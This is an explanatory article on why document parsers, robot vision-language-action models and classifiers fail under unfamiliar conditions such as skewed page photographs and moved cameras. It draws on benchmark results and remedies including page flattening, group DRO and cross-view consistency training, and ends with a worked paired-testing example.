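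A document parser turns a picture of a page into text that other software can use, keeping the tables, formulas and reading order. Many parsers first draw a rectangle around each region of the page, such as a paragraph or table, and then read what is inside each rectangle. They usually store a rectangle as two opposite corners, so its sides must be parallel to the edges of the picture. This suits scans, where the paragraphs line up with those edges.

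Suppose a paragraph is 1,000 pixels wide and 200 pixels high, and the page turns by an angle θ. The smallest upright rectangle that contains the paragraph now has these dimensions:

width = 1,000 cos θ + 200 sin θ

height = 1,000 sin θ + 200 cos θ

At 15° the rectangle measures about 1,018 by 452 pixels, 2.3 times the area of the paragraph. More than half of it shows something else, such as the margin or parts of neighbouring paragraphs, and the second stage may read those as part of the paragraph.

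Smaller angles can also cause parsing errors. Older programs often separate lines of text by looking for blank rows of pixels between them. If the lines are 40 pixels apart, a tilt of 2.3° brings the end of a 1,000-pixel line level with the start of the next, and the blank rows disappear. Software can correct this tilt by rotating the picture, but rotation alone can't correct the distortion from a camera held at a slant to the page. The slant makes parallel lines converge, and the far lines look shorter and closer together than the near ones.

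### The same pages in five conditions

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, tested parsers on the same 1,355 pages in five conditions. The pages come from OmniDocBench, a standard collection of papers, books, notes, financial reports and other documents with correct transcriptions. The five conditions are:

- scanned, including some stapled, bound or slightly crooked pages
- warped, meaning folded, rolled, crumpled or curved like a page in an open book
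- photographed from a screen, on displays ranging from an office monitor to a phone
- badly lit, with shadows, glare, dim light or a colour cast
- skewed, with the camera or the page at an angle, sometimes an extreme one

All five versions of a page have the same words, so differences in content can't explain a difference in scores. This is close to a paired test, in which each input appears in versions that differ only in the condition under study, but phone photographs are also less sharp than scans. The badly lit pages were photographed with phones too, so they are a better comparison than the scans for judging the effect of the angle alone. Cui and colleagues retook any picture that was too blurred to read, but they did not measure how accurately people read the rest.

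Each parser gets a score out of 100:

score = (100 × (1 − text error) + table score + formula score) / 3

The text error is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct the output, divided by the length of the output or the correct text, whichever is longer. The table and formula scores measure how closely the output matches the correct structure.

| Parser | Scanned | Badly lit | From a screen | Warped | Skewed |
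|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.68 | 73.38 | 66.89 | 59.34 | 37.98 |
| Marker | 70.27 | 66.31 | 63.65 | 58.98 | 41.27 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.59 | 76.02 | 71.65 | 66.53 | 61.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.43 | 80.88 | 76.75 | 76.26 | 75.00 |
| MinerU2.5 | 90.06 | 89.57 | 89.41 | 83.76 | 75.24 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 92.11 | 89.61 | 82.54 | 85.97 | 77.47 |
| GLM-OCR | 92.67 | 91.12 | 91.75 | 90.68 | 85.39 |
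| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.47 | 89.53 | 88.86 | 88.90 | 89.45 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.74 | 93.28 | 92.78 | 92.48 | 92.66 |

PP-StructureV3 and Marker are chains of separate tools that rely partly on fixed rules about page layout. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are general vision-language models, and the other five are small vision-language models built for documents.

PP-StructureV3 scored 47 points lower on skewed pages than on scans and 35 points lower than on badly lit photographs, so the angle probably accounts for most of the loss. Its score fell most on tables, from 79.06 on scans to 25.27 on skewed pages, while its text error rose from 9.4% to 55.7%. The skewed set combines mild and extreme angles into one score, so the loss on a slightly crooked photograph may be much smaller.

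Scores on scans are a poor guide to scores on skewed pages. DeepSeek-OCR 2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on scans (89.59 and 89.47), but Gemini 3 Pro scored 28 points higher on skewed pages, with no measurable drop from its score on scans. Either model would suit a company that scans its paperwork, but Gemini 3 Pro would be far better for one whose customers send phone photographs.

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 also lost only about two points between scans and skewed pages. The same team at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, made both the model and the benchmark. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a report on the previous version of the model, introduced the benchmark earlier in the year. That version also led the results at the time, with an average of 92.05. It could outline a region with several points, so the outline could follow a tilted or curved paragraph. The team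 also trained the model's layout component on simulated versions of the distortions that phone photographs produce.

These changes coincided with a rise from 77.47 to 91.66 on skewed pages, while the score on scans rose by only 1.3 points. The model improved most on the pages the team had targeted, but the team had also enlarged the training data and changed other parts of the model. The same team chose which distortions to train for and which to test, so the model may be less reliable on photographs that other people take.

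Cui and colleagues conclude that small specialised models consistently outperform much larger general ones under physical distortion. For skewed pages, that conclusion depends on Baidu's own models. GLM-OCR, the best specialised model from any other developer, scored 85.39, and five of the six general models, all except GPT-5.2, beat it.

### Flattening the page

In the comparison above, the skewed photographs may have differed from the badly lit ones in more than angle. Another way to test the effect of angle is to straighten the photographs and see how much accuracy returns. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *DocPTBench*, using 981 pages from an earlier version of OmniDocBench. Their photographed set has 981 simulated photographs and 400 real ones, which they made by photographing 100 of the pages in four conditions. They then ran all the images through a commercial tool that straightens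 and flattens pages. The table gives the error on English pages, out of 100, so lower is better. The last column is the share of the photographs' added error that flattening removed.

| Parser | Original page | Photographed | Flattened | Added error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR | 13.4 | 54.4 | 22.1 | 79% |
| MonkeyOCR | 14.6 | 46.4 | 18.8 | 87% |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 10.5 | 37.5 | 15.9 | 80% |
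| dots.ocr | 12.5 | 33.7 | 16.3 | 82% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 16.6 | 27.7 | 19.0 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 38% |

For five of these six parsers, flattening removed about four fifths of the added error, which is strong evidence that the shape of the page in the picture caused most of it. Blur and uneven lighting remain after flattening and probably explain much of the rest. These results may overstate the effect of shape, because most of the photographs are simulated and an artificial bend may be easier for software to undo than a real one. The flattening tool also appears to crop and enhance pictures, which could help a parser for reasons unrelated to shape.

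Du and colleagues blame the specialised parsers' losses on their use of rectangular regions. This explanation fits the two-stage parsers, but DeepSeek-OCR lost the most, and it turns the whole page into text in one step without drawing rectangles first. General models don't draw rectangles first either, and their results on the photographs varied widely, from a 3.4-point rise in error for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a 33.1-point rise for Kimi-VL. Rectangles can't be the only cause, and one-step models may fail because they have seen few tilted pages.

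A later study supports the link to page shape. Cai, Zou and colleagues (2026) report in *TeleOCR* that flattening the photographs in another set, Wild-OmniDocBench, substantially improved two-stage parsers. Their own two-stage model, TeleOCR, predicts points along the edge of each region instead of drawing a rectangle, and places more points where the edge bends sharply. It scored 88.53 on the unflattened photographs, and Baidu's PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 87.36. This is good evidence that Baidu's model can read photographs that its makers did not take. However, Wild-OmniDocBench uses pages from the same original collection, and the TeleOCR team reported the scores in a paper promoting its own model.

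### Photographs of unfamiliar pages

Baidu's model did much worse on pages from outside that collection. PureDocBench, described in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), has 1,475 pages that language models wrote as web pages, including invoices, medical records and contracts. Newly written pages are less likely to have appeared in a parser's training data. Each page has a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a "real" version, such as a phone photograph of a printout. The benchmark uses the same scoring formula as Real5-OmniDocBench.

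PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 64.46 on the clean pages and 54.24 on the real versions, far below its average of 93.19 on Baidu's benchmark. The camera can't explain the low score on clean pages. Either the layouts are harder or developers have tuned their parsers to pages like those in OmniDocBench, and the scores alone don't show which. The model lost about 10 points between clean and real pages, less than the average of 14.2 for multi-stage specialised parsers. Its training on distorted pages may have helped, although a model that already misreads many clean pages has fewer points to lose.

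Scores on clean pages were again a poor predictor of scores on photographed ones. TeleOCR scored highest on clean pages, with 87.16, but lost 18 points on photographed ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general model, ranked sixth on clean pages with 79.97 and first on photographed ones with 75.73. Claude Opus 5 was close behind, falling from 82.99 to 75.27. The average loss across all 58 parsers was 11.6 points.

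PureDocBench can't isolate the effect of camera angle, because its real versions also include photographs of screens and screenshots that had lost quality when shared on social media. Two reviewers found that the text in 83 of the 1,475 real images was too unclear to check. Without those images, the 51 parsers that were rechecked scored an average of 2.3 points higher and none moved more than two places in the ranking, so unreadable images explain only a small part of the loss.

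Errors of this kind can be easy to miss. On a slanted photograph of a creased menu, MinerU2.5-Pro left out the word "Hazelnut" from a dish's ingredients, though it read the word correctly in the other two versions. The output still looks like a complete menu, and a customer with a nut allergy would have no reason to doubt it.

### Robot arms and moved cameras

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs the next small movement of a robot's arm and gripper. It repeats this several times a second with new images until the arm completes the task.

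Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, where many succeed more than 90% of the time. LIBERO's tests normally use the camera positions that the models saw in training. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change to the tasks, one at a time:

- the arrangement of objects
- the position, direction or field of view of the camera that watches the scene
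- the robot arm's starting position
- the wording of the instruction
- the lighting
- the textures of the table and background
- noise in the camera image, such as blur

They tested ten models or variants. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by each of seven, and averages calculated from the results of all ten.

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Background changed | Arm's start changed |
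|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 4.1 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 41.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 50.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 6.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 24.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 37.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 43.7 |
| Average of all ten | 90.6 | 28.5 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 30.5 |

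On average, moving the camera did much more harm than changing the lighting or background. UniVLA completed 80% of tasks against a new background but only 4.3% with a moved camera. Changing the arm's starting position did almost as much harm as moving the camera, so unfamiliar images are only part of the problem. But π0-fast did about as well with a moved camera as with a new background.

The ranking of the changes partly depends on how large Fei and colleagues made each one. Centimetres of camera movement and levels of brightness have no common scale, so a more severe lighting change might have harmed performance as much as moving the camera did.

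When only the camera moves, the correct arm movement stays the same, but the soup can appears in a different part of the picture. A model that has learned to connect a place in the picture with a movement will reach for the wrong spot, even if it recognises the can. Other results from Fei and colleagues fit this explanation. Adding extra objects barely affected five of the models, but moving the target object sharply lowered success. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the instruction named a different object, such as tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to reach for the original object. The models may therefore have scored well on reworded instructions only because they were ignoring the words.

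A second camera on the robot's wrist helps a lot when the camera watching the scene is moved. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with both cameras, its normal setup, and with only the scene camera. After they moved the scene camera, the two-camera version completed 59.7% of tasks and the one-camera version 16.8%. The wrist camera travels with the gripper, so its close view of the object doesn't change when the scene camera moves. When they replaced the scene camera's picture with a black image but left the wrist camera working, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks.

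Moving the wrist camera can also cause failures. Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) found in *AnyCamVLA* that a 3 cm shift could halve the success rate. They tested a newer model, π0.5, on LIBERO's longest tasks with three sizes of change to the camera's position. The model completed 40.8% of tasks after the small change and 5.2% after the large one.

They also moved the scene camera by three different amounts and tried two remedies. The first was to train π0.5 further on recordings of the same tasks redrawn from many camera positions. The second left π0.5 unchanged and used a separate network to redraw the current images as the training cameras would have captured them, before passing them to π0.5. Redrawing two images took about 37 milliseconds, quick enough for a model that chooses about ten movements a second. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in simulation, averaged over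 LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Model | Small move | Medium move | Large move |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 85.2 | 54.9 | 46.2 |
| π0.5 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 |
| π0.5, trained on more viewpoints | 87.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, redrawn pictures | 95.2 | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| π0.5, redrawn pictures | 96.4 | 94.8 | 92.5 |

Without a remedy, π0.5 did well after a small camera move but completed less than half of its tasks after a large one, so a single score for all camera moves can hide most of the problem. Training on more viewpoints made success almost independent of the camera's position, but lowered it by about five points when the move was small. Redrawing the pictures worked better at all three sizes of camera move. Like flattening a photographed page, it turns an unfamiliar view into one like those the model was trained on, which suggests that π0.5 could still do the tasks and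 failed because the view was unfamiliar.

Redrawing works only if the system knows where the cameras are now and where they were during training, so someone has to measure the new position after a camera moves. Heo and colleagues also trained the redrawing network on images from 491 simulated scenes built to resemble the test environment, though with different objects and textures. Redrawing helped OpenVLA-OFT less than π0.5. With redrawn pictures after a large camera move, OpenVLA-OFT completed 49.6% of LIBERO's object-handling tasks, compared with 98.2% for π0.5.

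## Why the failures fall where they do

Nobody can test a model under every condition, so it would help to know where its errors are likely. Four claims from separate lines of research together suggest that many failures are predictable. Training collections contain far more examples of some conditions than of others, such as edited prose and objects seen from the front. Training lowers the average error, so rare conditions have little weight. Models therefore rely on cues that work in common conditions but may fail in rare ones. Finally, an ordinary test set can't show whether a model has this weakness. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

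### Habits in the training data

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether a simple classifier could tell which image collection a picture came from. They trained it on 1,000 pictures from each of twelve collections, and it was right 39% of the time on new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing. Some collections have more city streets and others more countryside, which could explain this result, so they repeated the test with only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, while PASCAL included unusual viewpoints.

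Differences between image collections affect accuracy. Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested it on all six. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 53.4% when classifiers were tested on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% when they were tested on the others. The Caltech-101 classifier fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, but the PASCAL one fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%. Among detectors, which also had to locate the cars, the one trained on PASCAL had the highest average on the other collections. PASCAL's varied viewpoints may have helped, but the collections differ in many other ways.

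Torralba and Efros suggest that photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways, and that this habit may affect all the collections. If so, comparing collections underestimates the problem. If no collection shows chairs from below, a recogniser can do well on all of them and still fail on that view. Tests that deliberately vary the angle, such as ObjectNet and the rendered objects, can reveal such failures.

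Newer methods and larger collections have not removed the problem. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) found that features from a deep network raised accuracy within each collection but left a large gap between collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) examined much larger collections. These had no labels in common, so it compared models on a task that needs no labels, using the loss, a measure of error that training reduces. For each collection, the model trained on it had the lowest loss. The study suggests combining collections, which may reduce the bias but can't add a viewpoint that they all lack.

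Text collections have habits too, as Widdows and Brew found when they compared Wikipedia with customer-service messages.

### What average loss rewards

A classifier's loss is usually a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Training lowers the average loss, in which each condition counts only in proportion to its share of the data, as it does in average accuracy. Suppose a condition makes up 1% of the data and the model's error on it rises from 5% to 50%. The average error rises by

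0.01 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points.

Training on the average can favour a model that is ten times worse in a rare condition, because lowering its error on the other 99% of the data by less than half a point could make up for the loss. How common each condition is in the data may be an accident of collection. In the medical records that *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) discusses, it depends on which combinations of tests doctors happened to order.

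However, this trade-off arises only if the model can't fit all its training data, and large neural networks often can. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied three datasets in which a misleading cue usually agrees with the right answer:

- Waterbirds contains pictures of birds pasted on to new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.
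- CelebA contains pictures of celebrities' faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training pictures show blond men.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to tell whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs have such a word in a second sentence that follows from the first.

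With standard settings, the networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly. On the test sets, their average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on the lowest-scoring group was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. They had apparently memorised the few training examples from the rare groups without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

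When Sagawa and colleagues penalised large parameter values heavily enough to stop the networks from memorising, accuracy on the worst group's training examples in Waterbirds fell to 35.7%, while average training accuracy was still 97.6%. Rare conditions can therefore suffer in two ways. A network that fits every training example has too few examples of a rare condition to learn a general rule. If the network can't fit every example, fitting the rare ones does little to reduce its average training error.

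### Cues that fail in rare conditions

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved to other corners.

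At least three rules would have solved the training set: going by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. A test set drawn in the same way can't show which rule a network has learned. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because of its design. The shortcut a model learns therefore depends on its design as well as on the data.

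Shortcuts also occur in practical systems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Recognisers also miss cows on beaches, since most cows in photographs stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger collections don't solve this, because they contain the same regularities.

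Shortcuts explain some failures on informal writing and unusual angles better than others. A clear case is the program that labelled English slang as Portuguese because of character sequences that were reliable evidence in long, edited texts. The robot models that did almost as well with a blank instruction had evidently learned to rely on the scene. A recogniser that fails on a bus seen from below may not be using a shortcut. Windscreens and bumpers are real parts of a bus, and the network may have no information about the underside.

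A background can cause trouble even without a misleading cue. D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions*, trained a network to recognise dog breeds, which they assumed had little connection with the backgrounds. Blacking out the background let the network learn more from the same number of pictures. After that, centring the dogs and making them the same size hardly helped, so the background was a larger obstacle than differences in the dogs' position and size.

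The argument is also a poor guide to which unfamiliar condition will be hardest. The probes for detecting errors in medical answers, which were trained on textbook prose, lost more accuracy on clinical notes than on colloquial questions, although slang might seem the more obvious problem.

### Equal scores, different failures

Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting parameters and the order of the examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. Those models may behave differently on other inputs, and the ordinary test score gives no way to pick the better one.

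An epidemic forecast is one example. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day when β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Early case counts can't distinguish the two, but in the standard model about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

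D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image recogniser, varying only the random choices between copies. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million images, but varied the random choices only in its final stage of training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, and how often two copies gave different labels.

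| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy, ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Accuracy, heavily pixelated ImageNet pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Disagreement, ImageNet categories shared with ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Disagreement, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

On ObjectNet, with its random angles and backgrounds, every copy of ResNet-50 lost about 50 points. Two copies would usually score within about half a point of each other, so training again with different random choices would not have helped. A loss this uniform suggests a cause that all the copies shared, such as the training data or the network's design. Alcorn and colleagues found that poses which fooled one network usually fooled others, which also fits this explanation.

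The copies disagreed on half of the ObjectNet pictures. This is weak evidence that they failed on different ones, because each copy mislabelled about 74% of the pictures and two copies can disagree by giving different wrong labels. Random choices mattered more for pixelated pictures, where the standard deviation was about 20 times that on ordinary ones.

Random choices in training can also affect how a model handles an unfamiliar camera. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from training than on the standard test set. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera type, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not fully explain the difference.

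For text, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to score how similar two sentences are. They compared the score for "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" with the score for "a doctor is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this difference in scores and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others, though all the versions did about equally well on the ordinary test. The random choices in training therefore affected how strongly a model relied on a stereotype, but the experiment did not involve informal writing.

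BiT lost 34 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet, while ResNet-50 lost 50, which suggests that larger models and training sets can narrow the gap. BiT had both more data and a larger network, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Its copies still varied more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

### Giving rare groups more weight

Retraining can test these explanations. If changing one part of the training shrinks the failure, that part probably contributed to it. The earlier retraining experiments had mixed results. Adding odd poses of 30 objects barely helped AlexNet with new objects, while training a probe on several registers recovered about a third of the performance it had lost.

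Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the weights of the groups without adding data. Let L be a model's average loss on a group and p the group's share of the training data. For m groups, ordinary training minimises

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₘLₘ

while group DRO minimises

the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ.

This protects against every possible mix of the groups, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest value, so the worst mix contains only the worst group. The two message classifiers described earlier had the same average accuracy, but the one that did better on informal messages is much better when judged by its worst group.

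Sagawa and colleagues' version keeps a weight for each group. When it processes an example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(ηL), where L is the loss on the example and η controls how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gradually gain influence.

Group DRO barely helped at first. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group. Group DRO worked only when Sagawa and colleagues also kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by penalising large parameter values or stopping training early. The table compares the best versions of each method, including a simpler one that shows the network all groups equally often.

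| Dataset | Average, ordinary | Average, equal groups | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, equal groups | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 11 to 41 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. The data were the same within each comparison, which means much of the original failure came from how training used the rare examples. But the method needs some rare examples, and someone has to name the groups and label the training data beforehand.

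Later comparisons found that simpler methods do nearly as well. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on the same three datasets and CivilComments. Averaged over the four, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training, 80.5% for group DRO and 78.8% for a method that discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, the discarding method kept only 224 of the 4,795 pictures but scored 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, where it beat the next best method by 8.4 points.

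Ordinary training also reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% in the original study, probably because Idrissi and colleagues searched a different range of settings. They chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set (labelled data kept aside for such choices). When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Average accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing between versions of a model, as the work on underspecification would predict.

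Other studies balanced the groups only when retraining a network's last layer. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the balancing method considerably changed worst-group accuracy but barely changed average accuracy. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) found that the groups need not be exactly equal in size, which helps when rare examples are expensive to collect.

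Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods when data was scarce and even the validation set had very few rare examples. Methods that first examine which features a network uses generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent one adds edited pictures to the training data to break the link between the misleading cue and the answer. They also found that, with so few rare examples, validation scores were an unreliable way to choose settings. With 20 such examples, for instance, a single changed answer moves accuracy on them by five points.

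### Showing a robot the same moment from two cameras

Changing the weights can't help with a condition that has no training examples, such as a new camera position for a robot trained with a fixed camera. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, therefore added the missing views to the training data. They used the robot model π0.5 and the camera tests from LIBERO-Plus, and blacked out the wrist camera throughout so that the robot couldn't use that camera's unchanged view.

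Researchers reset a simulator to moments from recorded demonstrations and drew each moment twice, once from the standard camera and once from a moved one, producing 338,575 pairs of pictures. The robot's correct movement is the same for both pictures in a pair, so any difference between the model's two outputs is caused by the camera change.

To choose a movement, π0.5 starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps towards a usable sequence of arm movements. At each step it predicts a velocity, which gives the direction and size of the shift. Let v₀ be its prediction from the standard view, vₚ its prediction from the moved view and u the correct velocity. Huang and colleagues trained it to minimise

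½(‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖vₚ − u‖²) + λ‖vₚ − v₀‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the squared size of a difference, and λ was 0.10. The first part penalises errors from either view. The second part, the consistency term, penalises disagreement between the views, and in their setup it made such disagreement cost about 2.8 times as much as it would have otherwise.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with the standard camera and with a moved camera, and splits the moved-camera results by type of move.

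| Training | Standard camera | Moved camera, all | Distance changed | Position around the scene changed | Direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 | 1.1 | 13.2 | 45.7 |
| Mixed cameras | 78.7 | 74.7 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 78.2 |
| Paired views, no consistency term | 93.6 | 79.8 | 72.7 | 79.9 | 87.2 |
| Paired views with consistency term | 94.2 | 87.2 | 81.9 | 87.9 | 90.6 |

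Adding paired views raised success with a moved camera from 16.8% to 79.8% even without the consistency term. This was about nine tenths of the total improvement, so most of the original failure came from missing views in the training data. Training on mixed cameras also recovered most of the lost success, but it lowered success with the standard camera by 12.4 points. Paired training avoided that drop, though pairing may not be the only reason, because the mixed-camera pictures came from a different source.

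The consistency term added another 7.4 points. This is the cleanest comparison because both models trained on the same pictures for the same number of steps. Huang and colleagues repeated it with three sets of random choices, and the worst run with the term (86.9%) beat the best run without it (80.7%). The small variation between runs suggests that random choices in training had little to do with the failure.

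The benefit of the consistency term depended on matching views of the same moment. To test whether the term helped only by making the model's predictions smoother in general, Huang and colleagues made it compare views of different moments, which call for different movements. Success fell to 25.8% with a moved camera and to 50.8% with the standard camera.

The model trained only on the standard camera was hurt most by changes in the camera's distance and least by changes in its direction. This ranking partly depends on how large each change was, as it did in the original LIBERO-Plus tests.

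In the main experiment, the training cameras came from the same range of positions as the test cameras. In a further test, Huang and colleagues left out parts of that range and compared paired training with and without the consistency term on the missing positions. The term helped when the camera was further round the scene, at a new distance or turned further than in training. It made results worse when the camera was higher. The training pairs included cameras raised by 8°, and at 15° the model with the term did worse in both training runs. In this experiment the term also lowered success with the standard camera.

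They also tested a real robot on three tasks, with three cameras recording each demonstration simultaneously. From camera positions not used in training, the robot completed 67 of 90 attempts with the consistency term and 48 of 90 without it. From the training positions, the results were almost equal, at 79 and 80. The hardest task was taking headphones off a stand, which the robot completed from new positions in 14 of 30 attempts with the term and 5 without it. Many of the remaining failures occurred as the gripper closed in, when the new views hid the thin headband.

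## Testing a suspected weakness

Huang and colleagues could measure the effect of a moved camera because each pair of pictures showed the same moment. The same approach works for any weakness that somebody can describe, and the tester needs no access to the model's inner workings. It has five steps:

1. State the suspicion precisely enough that a result could contradict it. "The classifier is bad at slang" is too vague, while "the classifier gets fewer customer messages right when they are written informally" can turn out to be false.
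2. Build or collect inputs that vary only in that condition.
3. Check that the correct answers have not changed.
4. Measure the difference in accuracy.
5. Vary the strength of the condition and measure again.

The change in the second step can be very small. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compares how people and language models judge tweets that differ in a single spelling, such as "What are you doing?" and "What are you doin?". Any difference between the two ratings must come from the missing letter or from ordinary variation between answers.

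The third step needs people who read the altered inputs without seeing the originals, because rewriting can change the meaning. For example, someone who rewrites "I am not satisfied" as "meh could be better lol" may have turned a complaint into a mild remark, in which case a change in the classifier's output is not an error.

The last step helps show that the condition itself is responsible for the errors. When Liu and colleagues made the typos they added more severe, GPT-5.2 lost more accuracy at each level, as expected if typos cause the errors. If the mildest rewriting had lowered accuracy as much as the heaviest, the cause might have been something that all the rewritten versions shared, such as a missing greeting.

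### A paired example

Suppose a company takes 200 labelled messages in formal wording and has someone rewrite each one informally. Its classifier classifies 188 of the formal versions correctly and 170 of the informal ones.

| | Informal version right | Informal version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal version right | 164 | 24 | 188 |
| Formal version wrong | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

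Accuracy falls from 94% to 85%, or 9 percentage points. The 170 messages with the same result in both versions don't affect the difference. Of the other 30, 24 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, so the drop is (24 − 6) / 200 = 0.09.

Another 200 messages would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√(24 + 6 − (24 − 6)² / 200) / 200 = 0.027

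or 2.7 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 14 points. The classifier almost certainly does worse on the informal versions, but the data fit a modest loss as well as a severe one.

McNemar's test asks how easily chance could produce such a lopsided split. If the rewriting made no difference, a changed result would be equally likely to go either way, and the 30 changes would split about 15 to 15. The test statistic is

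(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8

Chance produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and one of 10.8 or more about one time in 1,000. Treating the 30 changes as coin tosses gives a similar answer, about one in 700. Both calculations assume the company tested only one suspicion, because somebody who tests dozens of conditions will find some large differences by luck.

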